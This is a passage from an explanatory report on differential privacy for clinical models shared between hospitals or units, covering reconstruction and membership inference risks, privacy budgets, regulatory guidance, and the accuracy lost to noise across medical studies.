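For the first two datasets, the accuracy column gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0% for guessing and 100% for perfect predictions. For the liver scans, it gives the Dice score, which measures how well the predicted and true outlines overlap.

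| Dataset | Epsilon | Accuracy | Worst-case limit | Relaxed limit | Realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 1 | 65.0% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |
| | 8 | 68.8% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0% |
| | 32 | 70.0% | 13.2% | 4.0% | 0% |
| | 1 trillion | 70.8% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | No noise | 71.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HAM10000 | 1 | 15.6% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0% |
| | 8 | 37.5% | 1.2% | 0.04% | 0% |
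| | 20 | 42.8% | 22.3% | 0.8% | 0% |
| | 1 billion | 52.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | No noise | 51.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MSD Liver | 1 | Liver 42.8%, tumour 1.0% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 0% |
| | 8 | Liver 74.7%, tumour 3.0% | 18.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| | 20 | Liver 79.1%, tumour 5.6% | 74.2% | 27.4% | 0% |
| | 1 billion | Liver 91.2%, tumour 29.7% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | No noise | Liver 91.6%, tumour 28.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

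A strict budget ruined the models trained on the two smaller datasets. At an epsilon of 20, the liver model could barely find tumours, and an attacker could still reconstruct up to three quarters of the scans in the worst case. At an epsilon of a billion, neither small dataset showed a statistically significant loss of accuracy, but each result came from only five training runs, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

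The protection eventually fails as the privacy budget grows. At an epsilon of $10^{15}$, the attack recovered 39% of the liver scans with an error of at most 10%.

The realistic attack doesn't closely resemble a single transfer of weights. The malicious server set the batch size to one, so every gradient it received came from a single image. With the real batch size of 3,328, it could reconstruct less than 5% of the RadImageNet images even without noise. A unit that receives only the finished weights never sees individual gradients, so its chance of reconstructing an image may be low with or without noise, but Ziller and colleagues didn't measure that chance.

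### Why images need so little noise

An epsilon of a billion can't rule out membership inference, but it can stop reconstruction. In membership inference, an attacker uses the noisy weights to determine whether a patient's record was in the training data, whereas in reconstruction the attacker tries to recover the record itself.

Suppose a malicious server designs the network so that one patient's gradient is a copy of the patient's image, with 150,000 pixel values. Clipping limits the length of the copy, treated as a vector, to $C$, so a typical pixel value is $C/\sqrt{150{,}000}$, or about $0.0026C$. In the HAM10000 attack at an epsilon of a billion, the noise multiplier was 0.02, which means noise of $0.02C$ on each pixel. That is nearly eight times as large as the pixel value, so the attacker sees mostly noise.

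An attacker who already has the image can check all 150,000 values against it at once. The matches add up to a signal of size $C$, while the noise in the total is still $0.02C$. The signal is 50 times as large as the noise, so the attacker can be practically certain that the image was in the batch.

This argument is much weaker for the records that most intensive care models use. If a record has only 20 values, a typical entry in its copy is about $0.22C$, or 11 times the noise, so the attacker can read the record almost directly. To hide the record as effectively as the image, the unit would need a noise multiplier of about 1.7, which is in the range of ordinary DP-SGD. Ziller and colleagues tested only images, so their results don't justify an epsilon of a billion for a model trained on vital signs or laboratory results.

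Even with images, the attacker may not need every pixel. Someone who knows what head scans generally look like could use that knowledge to remove some of the noise, and someone who only wants to know whether a scan shows a tumour needs far less information than the scan contains.

A later audit by Knolle and colleagues linked some patients to clinical models with near certainty, which weakens part of the case for loose budgets. Ziller and colleagues considered membership inference to be of very low practical relevance, a view that is now hard to defend for every patient. Georg Kaissis worked on both studies. The audit doesn't contradict the finding that a little noise stops known reconstruction attacks on images.

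### One scale for three risks

To choose a budget between a strict one and an epsilon of a billion, a hospital needs to translate the noise into a risk it can judge. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) provide a way to do this in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*. They consider an attacker who knows every training record except one and has some idea of what that record might contain. The attacker may try to find a description that fits only the patient in that record, infer one of the patient's attributes, or reconstruct the whole record.

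For each of these, the baseline is the attacker's chance of success without the model. Kulynych and colleagues proved that the same limit applies to all three:

$$\text{success} \le 1 - f(\text{baseline})$$

Here $f$ is the trade-off curve, which gives the lowest possible share of missed members at each false positive rate. The baseline takes the place of the false positive rate, so the earlier table also applies to these attacks. With the noise in the table's second row, an attacker picking the right record from 100 equally likely candidates can raise the chance of success from 1% to at most 5.4%.

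Subtracting the baseline gives the attacker's gain, and the largest gain over all baselines summarizes the risk. For the four rows of the table, it is about 11, 28, 43 and 68 percentage points. The usual methods give much higher figures. For example, the US Census Bureau released state-level data from the 2020 census with an epsilon of 10.6. For that release, a standard formula gives a largest possible gain above 99 points, a method based on Rényi divergence gives 73, and Kulynych and colleagues calculate 52.

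A unit can therefore decide how much the model may improve an attacker's chances and add just enough noise to stay within that limit, instead of picking an epsilon by convention. In one experiment, Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to classify the sentiment of texts and limited the attacker's gain to 15 points. With their calculation, they needed about 20% less noise for the same limit than with the Rényi-based one, which raised the model's accuracy from 52% to 70%.

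A unit that wants strong protection against all these attacks still needs a fairly small epsilon. For a single release with Gaussian noise, limiting an attacker's gain to at most 15 points requires a noise multiplier of about 2.6, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 1.5.

A unit can also look at one realistic baseline instead of the worst one, but Kulynych and colleagues warn that this makes it easy to understate the risk. With the noise in the last row of the table, the limit on an attacker's success is 4.3% if the attacker has to choose among 10,000 equally likely records, but 94% if the attacker has already narrowed them down to three. Staff in another unit of the same hospital may know a good deal about the patients, so a unit should be wary of assuming a low baseline.

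### Who sets the number

No authority appears to have set a maximum epsilon for clinical models. The main US guidance comes from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In a draft, NIST (2023) wrote that an epsilon of up to 1 gives strong protection in most cases, but that the protection is less clear for values between 1 and 20, which many real systems use. NIST also listed how to set epsilon as an open question.

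*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published in final form in March 2025, explains how to assess a claim of differential privacy, but hospitals still have to choose the privacy budget, epsilon, themselves. Gary Howarth, a co-author, told NIST that "there is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness". He added that small groups tend to stand out more and may need more noise. More noise would further reduce accuracy for a small hospital unit, which already loses more accuracy than a large one at the same epsilon.

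European regulators ask whether the weights are anonymous, because the GDPR doesn't apply to them if they are. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, decided that authorities must judge each model trained on personal data individually. A model is anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it, from the weights or through queries, is insignificant for every person in the training data. The authority has to consider all the means that the hospital or anyone else is "reasonably likely" to use.

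The EDPB lists differential privacy among the techniques authorities should look for, but does not specify an epsilon. It also says that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. A hospital that uses an epsilon of a billion has little evidence of privacy beyond such tests.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) describe a test that is close to differential privacy. The assessor compares what someone could infer about a person from data produced with and without that person's record. An inference that works equally well both times reflects the population at large, but if it works only with the record, the data relate to that person. A small epsilon limits how much the record can change what someone could infer.

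The guidelines list membership inference as a risk and give the example of working out that someone belongs to a rowing club. Under them, an attack can succeed even if it works against only one person, provided the attacker is confident enough in the result to treat that person differently. In another example, an attack correctly infers one employee's salary, but it doesn't count because the attacker can't tell which employee. The weak attack on Llemr might also fail this standard, since most of its flags would be wrong when few candidates are members. An attack that identifies a few patients with near certainty would probably meet it.

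In these guidelines, the EDPB cautions against relying on an attacker's lack of motivation, because it is difficult to prove and can change. Ziller and colleagues' doubts about the attacker's motives therefore do little to show that the weights are anonymous. The EDPB also places only limited reliance on contracts, so a receiving hospital's promise not to attack the weights would not be enough to make them anonymous.

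The UK Information Commissioner's Office published its own guidance in 2025. Dodd and colleagues consider both this guidance and the EU's "reasonably likely" standard consistent with measuring attacks by their true positive rate at a low false positive rate. This measure focuses on the patients an attacker can identify with confidence, as the EDPB's salary example does.

The European rules may still change. The 2026 guidelines are a draft, and the consultation on them was due to run until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The European Commission has also proposed redefining personal data to match a recent court ruling. The National Law Review reports that the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor expressed "marked unease" about this proposal in February 2026.

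### Transfers within one hospital

IDPC's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026) dates the court ruling in EDPS v SRB to September 2025. Under the draft guidelines, which follow that ruling, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on what each could find out. In one of their examples, a hospital sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute, and whether the data are personal for the institute depends on its own means of identifying the patients.

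The same reasoning should apply to weights that one hospital sends to another. They could be anonymous for the receiving hospital even though the sending hospital still has the original records. They would not be anonymous if the receiving hospital were likely to pass them on to someone who could identify the patients.

The EDPB doesn't appear to treat transfers between units of one hospital as a separate case. Two units usually belong to the same legal organisation, which has the training records and is therefore better able to identify patients than an outsider would be. Keeping the weights inside the hospital could therefore make it harder to call them anonymous. The hospital can still use the weights as personal data if it has a legal basis, as it does for the records themselves.

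The 2024 opinion says that authorities may expect different levels of testing for a model available only to employees and one that anyone can download, because fewer people can attack the internal model. The draft guidelines, however, include rogue employees among the possible attackers. A hospital could reasonably accept a larger epsilon for weights that stay on its own computers, but before publishing a model trained on the same patients, it would have to add new noise and calculate a new guarantee.

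## How much accuracy the noise costs

Published estimates of the accuracy lost to noise range from no measurable loss to a complete loss of the model's ability to rank patients. Differences in the number of patients explain part of this range, but two early studies of the same intensive care database also reached very different results.

### The first private weight transfer

In 2018, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues published a test of passing privately trained weights between hospitals, which seems to be the first on clinical records. They combined DP-SGD with cyclical weight transfer, which Chang and colleagues had tested on images. Each hospital trains the weights with DP-SGD for one pass through its own patients, then sends them to the next hospital. A hospital leaves the cycle once it has used up its own privacy budget, an epsilon of 10 with a delta of 0.00001. Training ends when the model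 stops improving or all the budgets run out.

Training at other hospitals counts as post-processing for each hospital's patients, so adding hospitals trains the model further without weakening any patient's privacy guarantee.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested this on eICU, a public database of stays in American intensive care units. Their model used demographics such as age, the admitting unit, and the 50 most common diagnoses and laboratory tests from the first 24 hours to predict death. They trained it on the five largest hospitals (27,395 patients) and tested it on the next five (20,117 patients). The table gives the AUROC.

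| Hospitals | Pooled, no noise | Pooled, noise | Cycled, no noise | Cycled, noise | Loss in the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.743 | 0.683 | 0.738 | 0.662 | 0.076 |
| 2 | 0.760 | 0.720 | 0.762 | 0.706 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.794 | 0.780 | 0.789 | 0.753 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.804 | 0.785 | 0.797 | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 0.808 | 0.789 | 0.801 | 0.792 | 0.009 |

The loss shrinks quickly as hospitals join. More hospitals mean more training steps over which the noise can cancel out.

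The figures are not reliable to three decimal places. With only one hospital, pooling and cycling should be the same experiment, yet the two private models differ by 0.021. The loss of 0.009 with five hospitals is smaller than that difference, so the true loss could be zero or a few hundredths. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole fall in the loss from 0.076 to 0.009.

A hospital deciding whether to join can also compare the private cycle with training alone. A model trained at one hospital without noise scored 0.738, while private cycles scored 0.706 with two hospitals and 0.753 with three. So even a very large hospital needed two partners before the gain from their patients outweighed the loss from the noise. All these scores come from tests on patients at other hospitals, and a hospital's own model might score better on its own patients.

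The reported epsilon was 2.88 for the pooled model and at most 3.84 for the cycle, but the reported noise settings appear to give a weaker privacy guarantee than these values imply.

A second test used data from 994 breast cancer patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour data. The model used the activity of 500 genes to distinguish two types of breast cancer. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues grouped the patients into three sites. Noise lowered the AUROC of the cycled model from 0.650 to 0.643 with one site, from 0.719 to 0.701 with two and from 0.761 to 0.744 with three. These losses are small for so few patients, but the privacy budget was looser, with a reported epsilon of up to 6.11 at the smallest site. The models were also weak even without noise, so they had less accuracy to lose. In the pooled version with two sites, the private model scored slightly higher than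 the noise-free one, presumably by chance.

### Private averaging across 31 hospitals

A year later, Pfohl and colleagues used the same database to test federated averaging. For 65,509 admissions to 31 hospitals, they predicted 24 hours into each admission whether the patient would die in the hospital (7.3% did) or stay longer than seven days (34.4% did).

The first experiment used DP-SGD to train on all the records pooled together. At an epsilon of about 1, the AUROC for predicting deaths fell from 0.876 to 0.832, and for long stays from 0.763 to 0.73. That is a moderate loss of accuracy for a strict privacy guarantee, and it shows that noise alone doesn't ruin a model trained on this kind of record if there are some 50,000 admissions to learn from.

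Private federated averaging performed much worse. Each hospital trained for one pass over its data with DP-SGD in each of ten rounds. For deaths, the AUROC averaged 0.465 across the hospitals and ranged from 0.255 to 0.723. The model did worse than guessing at 20 of the 31 hospitals. Long stays were somewhat easier to predict, with a median AUROC of 0.592 and a range from 0.440 to 0.727.

Individual hospitals' scores mean little here because the samples could be small. The smallest hospital had about 127 admissions in the scoring set, with perhaps nine deaths. But an average score near 0.5 across 31 hospitals means the shared model had learned almost nothing about who would die. Without noise, federated averaging worked well, often nearly as well as pooled training.

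The private models still performed poorly with a looser privacy budget. Epsilon ranged from about 0.2 to 27 across hospitals, and the largest hospital, with 4,381 admissions, scored 0.312 for deaths at an epsilon of 22.6.

### What could explain the gap

The strictness of the guarantee can't be the main reason, because some of Pfohl and colleagues' hospitals did badly even with very loose privacy budgets. Hospital size is a more likely reason. Their hospitals averaged about 2,100 admissions, and the largest was about the same size as the 4,328-patient hospital that seems to be the smallest in the five-hospital cycle.

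The number of successive training steps also differs. In a cycle, each hospital continues from the weights the last one produced, so five passes through 27,395 patients in batches of 100 make about 1,370 successive steps. In federated averaging, the hospitals train in parallel, and ten rounds at an average hospital would make only about 170 steps with the same batch size. However, averaging across 31 equally weighted hospitals shrinks their independent noise by a factor of $\sqrt{31}$, or about 5.6. With more rounds or larger steps, federated averaging might have done much better.

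The settings probably reduced accuracy further. Each hospital used whichever clipping limit (0.1, 1 or 10) worked best when it trained alone, and nobody tuned the settings for the combined model. The noise is proportional to the clipping limit, so the server could be averaging weights from hospitals whose noise differed a hundredfold. Pfohl and colleagues think more experiments would probably find settings that work, but they doubt whether those would suit other data. They also warn that trying out settings on patients' records causes a privacy loss that studies, including their own, usually leave out of epsilon.

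The inputs also differed. Pfohl and colleagues used every laboratory order, result, medication, diagnosis and treatment from the first day, while Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues kept only the most common diagnoses and tests. More inputs mean more weights, and every weight receives noise. This can't be the whole explanation, because private training on pooled data still worked with the same inputs.

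Neither team ran private cycling and private averaging on the same hospitals with the same budget, and Pfohl and colleagues left that comparison to future work. The two teams' results are poor evidence that averaging is worse than cycling, and a later study suggests otherwise. As Tertulino and colleagues summarise it, Kerkouche and colleagues trained a model of hospital deaths across 314 hospitals with noisy, compressed updates and lost only a moderate amount of accuracy. However, Kerkouche and colleagues chose their best training round using the test patients, which makes any model look better than it is.

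### Losses across 74 medical studies

The review by Mohammadi and colleagues gives a wider view of work published up to March 2025. It concludes that models often keep clinically acceptable accuracy at an epsilon of around 10, especially with images, but often lose a great deal at around 1. The losses were worse in small datasets and in those that combined very different patients. These rows from the review show how much the results vary, with epsilon in brackets:

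| Data | Measure | No noise | Stricter budget | Looser budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT | AUROC | 0.997 | 0.92 (0.5) | 0.993 (8) |
| Chest radiographs | AUROC | 0.90 | 0.84 (0.5) | 0.87 (7.9) |
| Brain MRI | Accuracy | 90.1% | 81.6% (1) | 90% (10) |
| Speech disorders | Accuracy | 99% | 88% (0.9) | 95% (7.5) |
| Skin photographs | Accuracy | 69% | 43% (3) | 61% (10) |
| Tables of patient data | AUROC | 0.98 | 0.70 (1) | 0.92 (10) |
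| Artificial health records | AUROC | 0.80 | 0.66 (1) | 0.68 (10) |
| Tissue slides | Accuracy | 82% | 81% (2.9) | 78% (10) |

The tasks and measures differ, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. Even at the looser budgets, the loss runs from almost nothing for abdominal CT to 0.12 for artificial health records, where the model generates records instead of predicting an outcome. In the row for tissue slides, less noise unexpectedly gave lower accuracy, so chance differences between training runs can evidently be as large as the effect of the noise.

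The loss tends to be acceptable at an epsilon of 10, but there are many exceptions. Mohammadi and colleagues call the loss in brain MRI at that level modest, but their own table lists a fall from 88% to 78% at an epsilon of 5.6 for the study they cite. Most studies tried only one privacy budget, and many left out details such as the clipping limit, the noise or the number of training passes. Researchers may also be less likely to publish a private model that failed to learn, which would make the average loss look smaller.

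Much of this evidence comes from images, whereas intensive care units mostly work with tables of measurements in which the outcome is rare. Another review, *Safeguarding biomedical AI*, suggests that this difference affects accuracy. It describes a breast cancer model that lost no accuracy at an epsilon of about 1.9, scoring 96.1% against 96.0% for a pooled model without noise, and credits this to balanced data and careful tuning. Studies with many inputs or a rare outcome reported losses of 5% to 10% at similar epsilons.

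### Private weights used unchanged at another hospital

Most of these studies tested a model on patients from the hospitals that trained it. A receiving unit wants to know how accurate the model will be on its own patients, and accuracy is lower for them even without noise.

Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2023), in *Preserving privacy in domain transfer of medical AI models*, measured both losses with more than 590,000 chest radiographs from Vietnam, the United States, Germany and Spain. They trained networks on each of five collections, with and without noise, to recognise four conditions and healthy patients, then tested every network on the other four without fine-tuning. The private networks had a per-image epsilon between 0.72 and 1.17. The table gives the average AUROC at each receiving site, next to the score of a network trained there without noise.

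| Receiving site | Own network | Received, no noise | Received, noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| ChestX-ray14 (US) | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| CheXpert (US) | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| UKA-CXR (Germany) | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Moving a network to another hospital lowered accuracy far more than the noise did. Across all 20 transfers, the private network did worse than the non-private one in 11, better in 6 and the same in 3, with an average drop of about 0.005. The largest drop was 0.03, for a network moved from CheXpert to Germany.

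The study's full title says that privacy comes at "no performance costs", which is a little too strong. For cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, the AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.81, a statistically significant difference. The other differences were not significant, but that means only that they couldn't be distinguished from chance. The conditions were also favourable. The smallest collection had 15,000 training images, and every network started from weights trained without noise on 210,652 radiographs from another hospital, which usually reduces the loss of accuracy a good deal. Only the networks without noise trained on randomly rotated and flipped images, so noise was not the only difference between the two groups.

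Still, the main result is credible and useful for weight transfer. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that noise keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. If so, the noise removes some detail that helps only at the hospital where the network trained. This would explain why the loss of accuracy is visible at that hospital, as in the review's row for chest radiographs, and nearly disappears at others.

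A much smaller study found the opposite pattern. Adnan, Kalra and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning and differential privacy for medical image analysis*, trained a model to tell two types of lung cancer apart on tissue slides. They used 705 training slides from four hospitals in the public Cancer Genome Atlas and treated the hospitals as a federated network. Adding noise at an epsilon of 2.90 left accuracy at these hospitals unchanged at 82.3%, but lowered it from 74.1% to 70.7% at three outside hospitals.

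This could mean that noise hurts transfer when there are few training images, but the evidence is thin. In a separate comparison of noise settings, Adnan and colleagues report an outside accuracy of 74.0% with the same clipping limit, noise and epsilon. If that figure is typical, the loss almost disappears. The benefit of working together is clearer, since models that the four hospitals trained alone reached 64.8% to 70.9% on their own slides, well below the private shared model.

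### Two networks of real hospitals

Both image studies simulated the exchange between hospitals. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Model Predicting Bipolar Transition in Patients With Depression* used a working network of South Korean hospitals, each with its own training server. Its model predicts which patients with a first diagnosis of depression will be diagnosed with bipolar disorder within a year. Four hospitals supplied data on 17,631 patients, of whom only 279 received that second diagnosis within the year, and a fifth hospital tested the model.

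None of the hospitals had graphics processors for training, so the group cut the possible inputs from more than 21,000 to 100. This made training fast enough for ordinary processors and left fewer weights to add noise to. At an epsilon of 1.3, the shared model reached an average AUROC of 0.726 at the four hospitals and 0.719 at the fifth, with a 95% interval from 0.646 to 0.792. Models trained at single hospitals, also with noise, averaged between 0.642 and 0.707 over the four hospitals.

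On each hospital's own patients, though, the shared model did worse than the hospital's own model at three of the four hospitals and better at one, by 0.003. The gap was largest at Kangdong Sacred Heart Hospital, where the shared model scored 0.649 and the hospital's own model scored 0.705. Kangdong's patients also differed most from those at the other hospitals.

It is hard to tell from these figures how much accuracy the noise removes. The group tried a range of noise levels and clipping limits, then chose the strictest privacy budget that kept 95% of the best model's performance. This rule kept the loss small, at most about 0.04 if the best model scored around 0.76. The researchers say that a project should instead fix its privacy budget first, regardless of performance. The result does show that a model trained under a strict, stated budget can be usable in a real network, at least with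 thousands of patients per hospital and few inputs.

Noise lowers accuracy much more when there are fewer patients. The 2026 sepsis study, *Federated Learning for Multi-Center Sepsis Early Prediction with Privacy-Preserving*, used records of abdominal surgery patients from three Chinese hospitals. The hospitals had 371, 58 and 24 patients for training, and all 24 patients at the smallest had sepsis. The shared model's AUROC was 0.890 without noise and fell to 0.792 at a stated epsilon of 10, 0.682 at 5 and 0.638 at 1.

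Of the 195 test patients, 57 had sepsis. The model without noise caught 32 of them and raised 10 false alarms. The model with noise, at an epsilon of 10, caught 44 but raised 47 false alarms.

However, these budgets are not sound guarantees, because the researchers scaled the noise to the size of each hospital's actual update instead of clipping the update first. Nothing limits how much one patient can change the update. A correct calculation might require more noise or less. The study shows how fast a model trained on a few hundred patients deteriorates as noise increases, but not how much accuracy it would lose at a correctly calculated epsilon of 10.

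### Noise between units of one hospital

Almost all of this evidence comes from separate hospitals. An exception is *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (Tertulino, 2025), which simulated a federated network of five units in one Boston hospital: the emergency department, the discharge lounge, labour and delivery, and two medical units. Together the units had 466,351 admissions, and about 2% of the patients died in the hospital.

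Every unit used DP-SGD with the same noise multiplier, 1.5, but the privacy guarantee was much weaker for labour and delivery (epsilon 9.12) than for the very large emergency department (epsilon 1.19). The calculation counted rows of data after Tertulino added artificial patients to balance the outcomes, so the guarantee for a real patient may be weaker.

| Measure | No noise | Noise |
|---|---|---|
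| AUROC | 0.898 | 0.896 |
| AUC-PR | 0.255 | 0.215 |
| Share of deaths flagged | 44.3% | 67.4% |
| Share of flagged patients who died | 22.1% | 13.9% |

AUROC hardly changed, but AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, fell by 16%. AUC-PR is roughly the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, averaged over all cut-offs. Guessing would give an AUC-PR of about 0.02 here.

The two measures can give different results because deaths are rare. Among 1,000 admissions, about 980 patients survive. If the model ranks ten more survivors above a typical patient who dies, AUROC falls by only 0.01. But if staff have time to check only the top 40 patients, those ten survivors can push several dying patients out of that group.

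At the cut-offs Tertulino used, the model without noise would flag about 40 patients in 1,000, of whom 9 would die. The private model would flag about 96, of whom 13 would die. It identifies more of the patients who would die but more than doubles the number of alarms. Reporting only AUROC, as Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues did, could hide a change like this.

Tertulino attributes the change mostly to distorted probabilities, with the ranking of patients nearly intact. But AUC-PR depends only on how the model ranks patients, so the ranking near the top must have changed too. A receiving unit could correct for the distorted probabilities by choosing a new cut-off on its own patients, but this wouldn't repair the ranking.

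Part of the drop may be due to chance, because the comparison seems to rest on a single run. The model without noise had an AUC-PR of 0.255 in that run, but the same method averaged 0.230 over five runs. The private model's 0.215 is only 0.015 below that average.

The choice of inputs is a further problem. Tertulino's model used the number of diagnosis and procedure codes for each stay, which the hospital assigns only at discharge, when the outcome is already known. In a later study of 12 units of the same hospital, Tertulino and colleagues added no noise and found that including the discharge codes raised AUROC by 0.038. Adding artificial patients in each unit lowered it by up to 0.074, and scoring the last training round instead of the best one lowered it by up to 0.084. Most of the losses that researchers attribute to noise in models of hospital deaths are no larger than these changes.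 Comparing the AUROC of a private model in one study with that of a model without noise in another therefore can't show how much accuracy the noise removed, even if both studies used the same database.

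## Private fine-tuning from another hospital's weights

A small unit that starts from random weights and trains with noise may end up with a model that has learned almost nothing. Starting from another hospital's weights can prevent this, because the noisy training then only has to adapt a model that already works. The choice of weights strongly affects accuracy and also affects which patients have a privacy guarantee.

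### Why a good start makes privacy cheaper

DP-SGD adds noise at every step, so a model that needs fewer steps collects less of it. Fewer steps also spend less of the privacy budget, which lets the unit add less noise at each one. The unit with 500 patients needed a noise multiplier of 2.7 to stay at an epsilon of 3 over 50 steps. If received weights let it stop after 10 steps, about 1.65 is enough. Random noise builds up with the square root of the number of steps, so with the same step size, the total noise in the finished weights falls by a factor of

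$$\frac{2.7\sqrt{50}}{1.65\sqrt{10}} \approx 3.7$$

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, derived a limit on the error of a small network after private fine-tuning. Without the constants for the data, network and clipping, it has the form

$$\text{error} \lesssim e^{-aT} L_0 + \frac{b}{\sqrt{n}} + c\,\sigma_n$$

Here $L_0$ is the error before fine-tuning, $T$ the number of steps, $n$ the number of training examples and $\sigma_n$ the noise per step. More steps shrink the first term, but at a fixed epsilon $\sigma_n$ has to grow with $\sqrt{T}$, so they also enlarge the last term. A low $L_0$ lets the unit stop before the noise dominates.

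If the sender's data differ too much from the receiver's, $L_0$ can be higher than with random weights, and the formula then implies that the received weights do harm. To test the effect of a mismatch, Xu and Chen pretrained networks on upright photographs and privately fine-tuned them on rotated ones. Their larger network scored 91% with no rotation, 66% at 22.5 degrees and 43% at 45 degrees. Data from different hospitals don't differ by a rotation, so these figures are a poor guide to how much performance would drop between two real units.

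### Whose patients have a guarantee

If the receiving unit passes on the weights it has fine-tuned, there are four cases:

| Who trains with noise | Sending unit's patients | Receiving unit's patients |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Only the sender | Guarantee | No guarantee |
| Only the receiver | No guarantee | Guarantee |
| Both | Guarantee | Guarantee |

Noise from the sender alone is enough if the receiving unit keeps the new model to itself.

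In research, usually only the receiving hospital adds noise. Its privacy guarantee compares two fine-tuning runs that start from the same weights, one with a given patient's data and one without. The guarantee therefore holds for any starting weights but doesn't cover the people whose data was used to train those weights.

*TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (Abascal, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether people whose records were in the pretraining data are at risk from someone who can only query the fine-tuned model. The attacker imitates the training process by pretraining and fine-tuning many shadow models. For each record, the attacker collects the full list of probabilities that these models predict, then trains a classifier on the lists to tell whether the record was in the pretraining data. The attack worked on image and language models, in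 some cases even after fine-tuning with differential privacy. It has not been tried on clinical models. A receiving unit that holds the original weights could also attack them directly.

If the sender and receiver both add noise, the overall epsilon is usually the larger of their two epsilons rather than the sum. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) applies this general rule, which holds when the two stages train on separate data. With an epsilon of 8 at the sender and 1 at the receiver, a patient in only one training set has that side's epsilon, while a patient in both has up to 9. If only the receiver adds noise, a patient in both sets may have no meaningful guarantee, as Abascal and colleagues point out. Overlap should be common inside a hospital, where many patients move from the emergency department to intensive care. The hospital can avoid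 the problem by leaving shared patients out of one of the two training sets.

Receiving units also have to trust the source of the weights, since maliciously altered weights can endanger the data used for fine-tuning.

### Five starting points for chest radiographs

The most thorough test of private fine-tuning in medicine is the 2026 study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues. It used 591,884 chest radiographs from the same five collections as the group's 2023 study of transfer without fine-tuning. The task was to recognise an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, pneumonia, partly collapsed lung tissue, and radiographs with none of the listed findings. Every model was a network with 49.5 million weights, which began from one of five starting points:

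- random weights, which means training from scratch
- weights from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs
- weights from DINOv3, a self-supervised model, which learned from about 1.7 billion web images without labels
- weights from 153,255 radiographs in MIMIC-CXR, a Boston collection, labelled for the same five findings
- weights from the same Boston radiographs, but trained with DP-SGD at an epsilon of 7.93

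The researchers fine-tuned each of these on each collection at four privacy budgets and once without noise, for a total of 125 runs. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the findings and the five collections.

| Starting weights | Epsilon up to 1 | Up to 3 | Up to 6 | Up to 9 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiographs | 0.821 | 0.826 | 0.828 | 0.830 | 0.871 |
| Radiographs, private | 0.772 | 0.775 | 0.779 | 0.779 | 0.844 |
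| DINOv3 | 0.732 | 0.742 | 0.751 | 0.754 | 0.857 |
| ImageNet | 0.668 | 0.701 | 0.720 | 0.726 | 0.846 |
| Random | 0.521 | 0.524 | 0.528 | 0.529 | 0.639 |

The choice among the four pretrained starting points hardly matters without noise, but changes the score by up to 0.153 at the strictest privacy budget. The ordinary radiograph weights had the highest score in 24 of the 25 combinations of collection and budget, and tied with DINOv3 in the other.

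The top two rows also show how the average depends on which hospital adds noise. It is 0.871 when neither does, 0.844 when only the sender does, 0.821 when only the receiver does at the strictest privacy budget, and 0.772 when both do. Protecting the sender's patients therefore lowers the receiving hospital's average by 0.027 when it fine-tunes without noise and by 0.049 when it adds its own.

The private radiograph weights outperformed DINOv3 in all five collections at the strictest privacy budget, but did worse in all five when fine-tuning used no noise. A hospital that doesn't need to protect its own patients' privacy could therefore start from DINOv3 and avoid using data from another hospital's patients.

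The gain from radiograph weights was largest in the smallest collection, VinDr-CXR, which had 12,000 training images. At the strictest privacy budget, the network scored 0.905 when it started from radiograph weights and 0.594 when it started from ImageNet weights. In the other four collections, which had at least 77,870 training images each, the gain was between 0.097 and 0.145. This fits the idea that small receivers benefit most, although 12,000 radiographs is far more than many hospital units have.

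Training also peaked early, as the theory predicts. On VinDr-CXR, the network that started from radiograph weights reached its best score after 184 steps, while the one that started from ImageNet weights took 3,772. At step 184, epsilon was only 0.2. The privacy guarantee for the chosen model is still the whole run's epsilon of about 1, because the researchers selected that model after training had finished.

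They also set the noise for 150 passes through the data, regardless of the starting weights. A hospital that planned a shorter run could use less noise for the same epsilon, so the study may understate the benefit of good starting weights.

In 7 of the 100 private runs, the model performed best after its first pass through the training data. All seven runs started from one of the two sets of radiograph weights. These weights already formed a working classifier for the same findings, and more noisy training could make it worse. The hospital may not have needed to fine-tune at all, but the study reports no results for the received weights used unchanged. Using them that way would have caused no privacy loss for the receiving hospital's patients.

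### Training fewer weights

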